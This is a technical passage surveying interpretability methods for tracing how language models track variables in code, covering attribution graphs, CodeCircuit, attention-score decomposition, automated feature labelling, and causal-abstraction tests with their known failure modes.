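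When the model writes line 5, two of the four data dependences cannot appear in its attribution graph because they involve lines 9 and 10, which have no tokens or features yet. The model may already have planned these lines, but the plan would have to appear as features on earlier lines. The dependency graph of the finished program is therefore the wrong reference at this point, and a graph of only the lines written so far would be fairer.

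Writing line 5 doesn't require the value of `mid` either. If a prompt instead set `low` to 36 and `high` to 59 and asked for `mid`, the model would have to add them and halve the sum, rounding down to 47. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds these two numbers in plain arithmetic. One path used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5, while others estimated the sum's size at different levels of precision. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The single operation `low + high` could therefore correspond to several parallel paths in the model.

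The number of steps in an attribution graph path also need not match the number of hops the model followed, because the step count depends partly on the transcoder design. For the same model and a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with Ameisen and colleagues' design, which merges repeated steps.

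Attribution graphs omit features that other features kept inactive, even if activating them would have changed the model's output. Dynamic dependency graphs have a similar limitation. In both cases, researchers need a counterfactual run to find what the graph omits.

### CodeCircuit

He et al. asked whether the overall shape of an attribution graph can show that generated code is wrong, without trying to match individual edges. They used Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, to write solutions to tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and from Java and C++ versions of the same tasks. They built one graph for each line of code, for a total of 1,447 for Python, 3,126 for Java and 3,423 for C++.

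Each graph traces up to ten candidates for the next token at a single position, so explaining the `low` and the `high` in line 5 separately would require a graph for each.

He and colleagues reduced every graph to a list of statistics, in three groups:

- Size and confidence: the number of active features, the numbers of features and error nodes left after pruning, the probability of the likeliest next token, and how spread out the probabilities are.
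- Activity: how strongly the remaining features are active, how many there are in each layer, and how much influence comes from error nodes.
- Shape: the density of edges, the number of disconnected parts, the length of paths from the prompt to the output, and how far the paths run through a few central nodes.

Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables of numbers, then learned to predict from these statistics whether a line was correct. The labels for training and testing came from GPT-4o, which read each program line by line and judged whether each line was correct.

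In the table, AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks incorrect lines above correct ones, and guessing again gives 0.5.

| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines labelled incorrect | 18.4% | 38.3% | 33.2% |
| AUROC, CodeCircuit | 0.799 | 0.681 | 0.722 |
| AUROC, best baseline | 0.514 | 0.575 | 0.591 |
| AUROC, CodeCircuit trained on another language | 0.532–0.554 | 0.587–0.622 | 0.571–0.593 |
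| Correct lines flagged when catching 95% of incorrect ones | 77.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

CodeCircuit clearly beat the baselines when it was trained and tested on the same programming language. But most of the baselines are single scores, such as the model's confidence in its output, and are not trained on labelled lines. A classifier trained on the same labels but with simpler inputs would have been a fairer comparison. The last row shows that a programmer who wanted to catch nearly all the errors would also have to check most of the correct lines, so the method is still far from practical use.

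The scores don't support the claims by He and colleagues that the transfer between languages is robust and that errors have a universal structure. The researchers compare the transferred classifiers only with the model's confidence, which scored 0.541 on C++. The best C++ baseline scored 0.591, above the classifier trained on Python and almost level with the one trained on Java.

The labels are a more serious problem. GPT-4o was told to mark a line wrong if it violated the task, and to mark every later line wrong too. If line 10 of the binary search contained a bug, the harmless `return low` on line 11 would also count as incorrect. The classifier therefore learned to predict whether an error had occurred by a given line, which becomes more likely as a program goes on.

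This makes a shortcut possible, because the number of active features generally grows with the length of the text and so indicates how far down the program a line is. It was also one of the statistics that differed between correct and incorrect lines, by about half a standard deviation. The baselines do not include a classifier given only the line number, which would measure how much this shortcut explains. The shortcut would also be consistent with the rise in AUROC on Python from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, which He and colleagues attribute to the richer activity that longer programs produce.

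Even an accurate prediction would not show which variable the model had lost track of, because the statistics don't include what a feature represents or whether it was active at `low`, `high` or a bracket. He and colleagues treat a large contribution from error nodes as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it may only mean that the transcoder approximates the model poorly on that kind of code.

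### Repairing a binary search

He and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity to correct an error. The model had written `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, which can make the search run forever. If `low`, `high` and `mid` are all 3 and the item there is larger than the target, `high` stays at 3 and the loop repeats.

In the attribution graph, they traced the error to one feature in the middle layers, which they interpreted as a habit of "greedy matching". When they set that feature to zero and ran the model again, it wrote `high = mid - 1` and completed a correct program. They report that strengthening features related to variable binding also corrected some errors, but do not say how many.

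The repair shows that the feature affected this line, and is more direct evidence than the classifier's scores. But it is only weak evidence about variable tracking, because the faulty and correct lines have the same dependencies. In both, `high` gets its value from `mid` and depends on the same tests. The model had chosen the right variable but left out the subtraction.

It is also a single example without a comparison. A small change to a model's activity can alter a choice between two likely tokens for many reasons. To account for this, He and colleagues would need to suppress other features of similar strength and count how often the bug disappeared. Vasson and colleagues made such a comparison when they steered variable roles, and random features did almost as well as the selected ones.

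### Why the model looked at one definition

For variable tracking, the biggest gap in an attribution graph comes from step 3. Holding attention fixed lets researchers trace what a head copied from one position to another, but not why it read from that position. The earlier program with a reassigned `x`, now with a query, is an example.

```
x = 1
y = x
x = 2
#x:
```

The answer is 2. An attribution graph could show a strong edge from the `2` on line 3 to the output `2`. The same edge would appear whether the model found the latest definition of `x` or copied the last number in the program. The two methods differ in how the head selects its position, and the graph treats that selection as fixed.

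The gap probably matters most in pretrained models. In Jin and colleagues' runs of Qwen3-8B, where the root value stays on its own line until late, an attribution graph could show one edge from that value to the answer and miss the earlier steps that determine which line the model reads. In Wu, Geiger and Millière's small model, a graph could show the value moving from line to line but not why the model took each line's value from its parent.

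Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their graphs "essentially useless" for some prompts. Their first example is a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model found it by matching the word "Aunt". Looking up a variable is much the same task, because the model has to find an earlier `x` and copy what followed it. Their usual interventions can't show how the model found the earlier word either, because those interventions also keep attention fixed.

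### Tracing the choice

Four months later, Anthropic published a method for explaining attention. A head computes a score for every pair of positions and then converts the scores into attention weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, divide the score into contributions from pairs of features. If f is a feature at the position that reads, i, and g is a feature at the position it might read from, j, then

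```
score[i, j] = sum over f at i and g at j of  a[f] · a[g] · (v[f]ᵀ · W_QK · v[g])
              + terms for constants and errors
```

The head's matrix W_QK determines which pairs of features increase its attention. A large term means that this pair of features made the head more likely to attend to position j. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributed to each edge of the attribution graph, to identify which heads to examine.

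In the Aunt Sally example, the attention scores of the heads that fetched "Sally" depended partly on whether a word was a name and partly on whether it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's or uncle's name based on the "Aunt" before it. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this mark in the relevant heads' scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This mechanism resembles the circuit in Exoo and colleagues' small transformer, where a later head searches for the names stored with the numbers.

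The method explains individual scores, but a head's choice depends on the differences between them. In the program with two definitions of `x`, suppose matching the name adds 4 to the scores of both the `1` and the `2`, and something about the later position adds another 3 to the score of the `2`. The head would then give the `2` 95% of the attention it splits between these two positions. A list of the largest terms would put the name match first, although it does not affect the choice between the definitions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of other positions by hand but cannot yet pick out the decisive differences automatically.

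The missing 3 points might come from position, which their analysis largely leaves out. They note that if a text contained several names with titles, the model should attend to the most recent one, but they leave that question for later. Code raises the same question when a variable is reassigned and the model must determine which definition is current.

The new method also has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, instead of transcoders, to limit the number of possible routes through the heads. Contributions through the MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. The graphs also still contain error nodes. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attended to features marking the correct answer, but they could not trace how the model had identified that answer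 because part of the computation ran through error nodes.

They list entity binding and state tracking as subjects for future study. The method can be used to study why an attention head read one definition and not another, but none of their examples does this yet for variables in code.

Other researchers have since made attention easier to trace. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University added a second kind of node, which represents attention. According to *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on the feature-exploration website Neuronpedia, users can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and see which pairs of features made each attention node read from a position. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model use fewer attention links. In one example about opposites, five links carried 80% of the contribution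 from features for "large" to the output "small".

Of these methods, the one in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) may be the most relevant to variables. It divides the space in which an attention head compares positions into a few interpretable parts. In large language models, some of these parts correspond to binding.

### Who labels the nodes

To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually read texts in which it is strongly active and look at the tokens it makes more likely. They then group features that play the same role into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand because the automatic grouping methods they tried could not produce all the groups they needed. The work takes one to two hours for a full graph, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*.

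People also misinterpret features. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", because of the text that followed it in the examples. They noticed the mistake because they could test every sum of two numbers below 100. No such complete test exists for a feature that seems to mean "upper limit of a search".

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates the whole process for Llama-3.1-8B, using the model's individual MLP neurons instead of learned features. For each neuron, it computes how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the contributions from the description alone. Each description is scored by the correlation between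 the predicted and actual contributions.

On eight groups that people had selected for a question about the capital of Texas, the model's descriptions scored 0.774 for inputs, compared with 0.779 for an expert's. They scored 0.812 for outputs, compared with 0.648 for the expert's. The comparison favours the model because Arora and colleagues kept the best of its 20 attempts for each group.

They also tested whether the groups affect the output. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, as the label suggests. The labels were less reliable for a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous advice about pills. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, but switching off one labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered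 it to zero, when the label suggests it should have risen.

ADAG could suit dependency graphs better than the usual descriptions. It measures contributions from every token in the prompt, however distant, so it could show whether a neuron active on line 5 depends on the `high` from line 3. But its calculation also treats attention as fixed, so it would not show why the model attended to line 3.

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method on Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. They compared the results with 15 human-labelled graphs, using two tests. In the first, a model has to pick which of ten features belongs to a supernode. In the second, it has to identify which five of ten texts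 activate the supernode's features.

| Supernodes | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

GPT-5 mini did better than people in the first test partly because it formed its groups from the feature descriptions, and the test uses the same kind of descriptions. In the second test, which uses the texts themselves, people and the model did about equally well.

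The method also found intermediate steps. For 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it produced a supernode for the unnamed state or country. Suppressing these supernodes made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

It largely failed when tested on about 200 additions. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernode names described a step of the calculation, while most referred to digits or symbols in the prompt. Yet the supernodes in a sample of these graphs scored 87% in the first test. A high score therefore shows that the features in a group belong together, but not that the label explains what the model is doing.

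Code may cause similar problems. Patel and colleagues' method ignores each feature's position and the edges between features, so it could group features for the `high` on line 3 with features for the `high` on line 10. The graph would no longer distinguish two definitions that the dependency graph separates. The method also instructs GPT-5 mini to leave out most features that concern grammar or sentence structure, which in code might remove features for assignments or loops.

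Neither group of researchers tested its labels on code, but Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) labelled neurons in a small OpenAI model trained only on Python. They report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that existing labelling tools gave descriptions as vague as "snippets of code". They wrote a tool specifically for Python, which gave more useful labels such as "for loop and its iterable".

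## Testing whether a dependency graph describes the model's computation

Researchers can test whether a dependency graph describes what the model does by treating the graph as a causal hypothesis that predicts how the model's output will respond when they change something inside the model. They need such a test because sensible labels on every node don't show that the graph is accurate. In causal abstraction, the framework for these tests, researchers check whether a simple algorithm, here the program's assignments and the links between them, gives the same outputs as the neural network after the same changes.

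1. Match each node of the graph to a part of the model, such as the vector at one token and layer.
2. Pick an original program and a counterfactual one. In the graph, replace one node's value with its value in the counterfactual program, and recompute everything that depends on it.
3. Make the same replacement in the matching part of the model. This is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention.
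4. Compare the two outputs.

In the running example, the node for q on line 3 has the value 8. In a counterfactual program that starts with `b = 5`, q is 5. Setting q to 5 in the original graph makes z equal 5, so the model should answer 5 when the vector matched to line 3 is replaced with the one from the counterfactual run. Replacing the value of d with 7 should leave the answer at 8, because z does not depend on d.

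The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

```
accuracy = swaps after which model and graph give the same output
           / all swaps tested
```

If the outputs agree after 170 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 85%. The success rates Wu and colleagues report for patches in their small model are a version of this score, limited to changes in the root value. A swap that has no effect can also count as agreement. If a node has only two values, both equally common, two random programs have the same value there half the time, so an accurate model would already score 50% without any intervention.

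### Changes that separate rival explanations

In the running example, the model could reach the answer 8 in at least three ways. It could carry the value one link at a time, from line 1 to line 3 to line 5. It could skip a link by copying the name b from line 3 into the vector at line 5, then using that name in a later layer to retrieve the 8 directly from line 1. Or it could copy the constant on line 1 to the colon regardless of the query.

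| Change | One link at a time | Skipping a link | Copying line 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit line 1 to `b = 5` | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Edit line 3 to `q = c` | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Keep the program, but replace the value held at line 3 with 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Keep the program, but stop line 5 from reading line 1 | 8 | Probably wrong | 8 |

Changing the root value doesn't distinguish between any of the three explanations. Changing the pointer on line 3 distinguishes the copying rule from the other two, because z now leads through c to 3. The first two explanations always give the same answer, so telling them apart requires changing something inside the model.

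In the third row, researchers patch the vector at the end of line 3 with one from a run on the `b = 5` program. Line 3 is `q = b` in both programs, so the patch changes the value but not the name. The answer becomes 5 if the value passes through line 3, and stays 8 if line 5 takes only the name from line 3. As with other patches, researchers have to repeat this one at every layer.

Even if the answer were 8 at every layer, the model might use both routes and rely more on the direct one. To check, researchers could patch line 3 while blocking line 5 from reading line 1. If the value also travels through line 3, the answer should then be 5.

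In Wu and colleagues' small model, patches on both later lines of a three-hop chain changed the answer, which favours the explanation that the model follows one link at a time. That model has a shortcut for constants on line 1, so a proper test should start the chain lower down. Jin and colleagues found that cutting the links that span several lines in Ouro-1.4B, with a small trained edit, shortened the chains the model could follow, which favours the explanation that it skips steps. Neither explanation fits the unedited Qwen3-8B, where the root value stays on its own line until the late layers. A graph whose nodes hold values would fail the third test there, even though the model uses the program's edges, but a graph whose nodes hold information about where to find the value might pass. The hypothesis therefore has to state what each node holds as well as how the nodes depend on each other.

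The score also depends on which edits the researchers choose. Suppose a model copies its answer from line 1, and researchers test it on 100 edits of the running example. The model agrees with the chain-following graph 100% of the time if every edit changes the constant on line 1, but 50% of the time if half of the edits redirect line 3 to c instead.

### Finding the matching parts

Wu and colleagues chose the matching tokens by hand, using the program's graph. This works when a whole vector can stand for a node, but a vector usually holds several things at once, and a single variable can be spread over many of its numbers. Distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and others developed, looks for the directions in the vector that hold the variable. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, describe it as learning a matrix R with a few columns, all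 of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If h comes from the original run and h_cf from the counterfactual run, the swap is

```
h_new = h + R · Rᵀ · (h_cf − h)
```

This replaces the part of h that lies along the columns of R with the corresponding part of h_cf and leaves the rest of h unchanged. For example, let R have the single column (0.6, 0.8), and let h be (1, 2) and h_cf be (3, 3). The component along that column is 2.2 for h and 4.2 for h_cf. The swap adds the difference, 2.0, times the column to h, which gives (2.2, 3.6). The result has the same component along the column as h_cf, although neither of its entries matches the corresponding entry of h_cf.

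Distributed alignment search trains R so that the model's output after each swap matches the graph's prediction, and keeps the model's weights frozen. Because it trains on the same outcome that the test measures, a high score on its training programs is weak evidence that the graph describes the model's computation.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares such methods on four tasks and five models. One track tests methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that matter most for a task. The best methods there either estimated each connection's effect or trained a mask to switch connections off. The other track tests methods for finding a variable inside a vector. Distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's individual neurons.

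The first result is not very surprising, since distributed alignment search trains on the variable it has to find. The second matters more for dependency graphs of variable tracking. Much of their appeal is that their features are readable, but a feature that is easy to label may be no better than a raw neuron for changing a variable.

Entrants in a competition based on the benchmark later improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods helped to find circuits and that nonlinear projections helped to find variables, although only one team entered the track for finding variables. Nonlinear projections raise a new problem because the projection itself might perform computation that researchers then attribute to the model.

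### A flexible enough map fits almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The main assumption is that the vectors in each layer still determine the entire input. The map can then recover the program from the vectors, compute the value the algorithm's node should have, and convert the result of the swap into a vector that makes the later layers give the predicted answer. The map can therefore track the variable even if the model does not.

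They also showed this in practice with a task in which a sentence names two people and says that one gave something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one inner node, which records the order of the names. When the map was nonlinear, untrained Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps, although they could not do the task.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training on a limited set of examples will find one that works on other examples. In the same experiments, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split into training and test examples would have missed the problem. Tests on programs should therefore hold out variable names and values from the map's training data, as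 well as whole programs.

Researchers can also restrict the search to linear maps. In Sutter and Minder's experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model improved. However, it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may have learned some of the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard noted in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do store some that way. If large language models usually store variables linearly, a search restricted to linear maps would miss few of them.

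### Linear maps can mislead too

A later result weakens this defence. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used linear maps to "find" a rule that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural, which no competent model of English follows. The maps, trained on Pythia-1B, had only slightly more freedom than distributed alignment search normally has. Swaps along the resulting direction made the model favour plural verbs after feminine subjects, as the false rule predicts.

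For example, suppose the first number in a vector is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no later part of the model uses it. The second number makes a plural verb likely when it exceeds 0.5, and it is 0 for both subjects. The masculine vector is then (−1, 0) and the feminine vector is (1, 0). If R is the diagonal between the two axes, replacing the masculine vector's component along R with the feminine vector's gives (0, 1). The second number now exceeds 0.5, so a plural verb becomes likely, even though gender doesn't affect the verb in a normal run.

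In code, a search could similarly link a direction that only records which variable appears on line 3 to a direction that raises the logit of the token `3`.

The same problem may affect more plausible hypotheses. For two-digit addition, which is also in the benchmark, a natural hypothesis has a node for carrying the one. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, but standard distributed alignment search could not find the carry, while the slightly freer maps could. When Sutter and Yao's team removed the two dimensions that the map had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The 0.3-point drop is a little larger than that spread, but far too small if the model depended on those dimensions for carrying. This is strong evidence that the model does not depend on them, but not proof, because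 models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of map could also use the carry to change the sum by amounts other than 10, which real carrying never does.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned earlier that a swap can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. Zhengxuan Wu and others (not the group behind the small model) replied that a direction that does this is not necessarily wrong, and that it still lets researchers predict and control the model. That defence is reasonable if the goal is to steer a model, but it is not enough to support a dependency graph meant to show how the model normally finds a variable's value.

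### Several explanations of one behaviour

The other major objection is that several different explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

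They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 matches with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So a perfect score wasn't enough to identify which algorithm the network used or where it was implemented.

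The median number of perfectly matching explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks but also have far more capacity, so these experiments do not show how many explanations to expect for them.

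Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this question in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their task is close to looking up a variable. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, and when A B C appears again, the model must continue with D. They ran an automatic circuit search, using common words in some runs and rare words in others, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, but those found with rare words generally worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

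The test could detect real differences. In small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, direct ablations had shown that the rules used different components, and the search found circuits that differed in both function and structure. This makes the number of circuits less worrying, because many of the differences between them may come from the search rather than the model. It does not resolve the problem that two different algorithms can both fit perfectly.

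They also found that a common way of scoring circuits overstates their accuracy, because it keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the circuit leaves out. Keeping only the selected connections lowered accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. This matters for a dependency graph because it is mostly a set of claims about edges. A test that keeps all of a head's connections can show that the head is useful without showing that the edge drawn in the graph is.

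*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching outputs also do not establish where in the model each variable is located. Showing the value of q on a particular token implies that q is located there, which needs to be tested against other tokens and layers.

### Where a graph holds and where it fails

A score between chance and perfect can mean that a graph is slightly wrong for every program, or exactly right for some and useless for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing these cases. The researchers take prompts that the model answers correctly, swap the matched vectors between every pair, and link two prompts if the results of the swaps in both directions agree with the hypothesis. They look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict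 which new prompts belong to it.

One hypothesis tested was that a model finds an item in a list by its position. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, with lists of ten groups, only 24% of all pairs agreed in both directions. The method separated prompts about the first three groups and the last one, where the hypothesis mostly held, from prompts about the six in between. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had found the same pattern by checking each position. Sorting new prompts by position alone gave a group with 90% accuracy, while sorting by features inside the model gave one with 98%.

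Suppose a graph for reference chains fits every program except those whose root value is on line 1, which make up a fifth of the total. The overall score of 80% wouldn't show that the graph fits all the other programs, or that the model uses a shortcut when the root value is on line 1. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with one variable, and they warn that large groups may be harder to find when several variables interact, as they do in a long chain.

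### Checks for a visual tool

A tool that draws a dependency graph over a model could display the results of these tests beside the graph. It should first show the threshold for drawing an edge and the number of programs used, both fixed before the test. Agreement on 19 of 20 programs is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 76% to 99%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, 198 correct answers out of 200 gave a narrower range, from 96.4% to 99.7%.

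Jin's group also set a threshold in advance. They predicted how late in a model their small edit could be made and still work, and required the prediction to be close enough in at least three of four new models. It passed with exactly three. But over all nine models, its average error was 2.22 layers, compared with 2.27 for a rule they found afterwards that always picked 48% of the model's depth. The display should include a baseline because a prediction can pass its threshold and still be hardly better than a simple rule.

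Controls should match the test they accompany. If the tool blocks ten attention links to test an edge, it should also block ten random links in the same layers. If it searches for directions, it should repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model and with a deliberately wrong graph, such as one in which z gets its value from d. If the wrong graph scores nearly as well, the test provides little support for the right one. As a further check, the tool can remove the directions that the search found, as Sutter and Yao's team did.

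The display should show changes to pointers separately from changes to values. Wu and colleagues' heatmaps cover only changes to values. Compared with the programs used in the search, the test programs should have new variable names, longer chains and root values on different lines.

The display should also show what the graph doesn't explain. This includes the share of swaps whose outcomes it predicted wrongly, broken down by chain length and the position of the root value, and any part of the model that the method held fixed, such as the attention weights in an attribution graph. An edge that failed its test should look different from an untested one.

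Even a graph that passes these checks may not help its readers. A study could test this by giving some participants a program with its graph and others the program alone, then asking both groups what the model will answer after a change to the program. If the model is nearly always right, participants can predict its answer by working through the program themselves, and the graph will seem useless even if it is accurate. The study therefore needs programs on which the model makes mistakes or takes a shortcut, and it should score participants against the model's actual answer, not the correct one.
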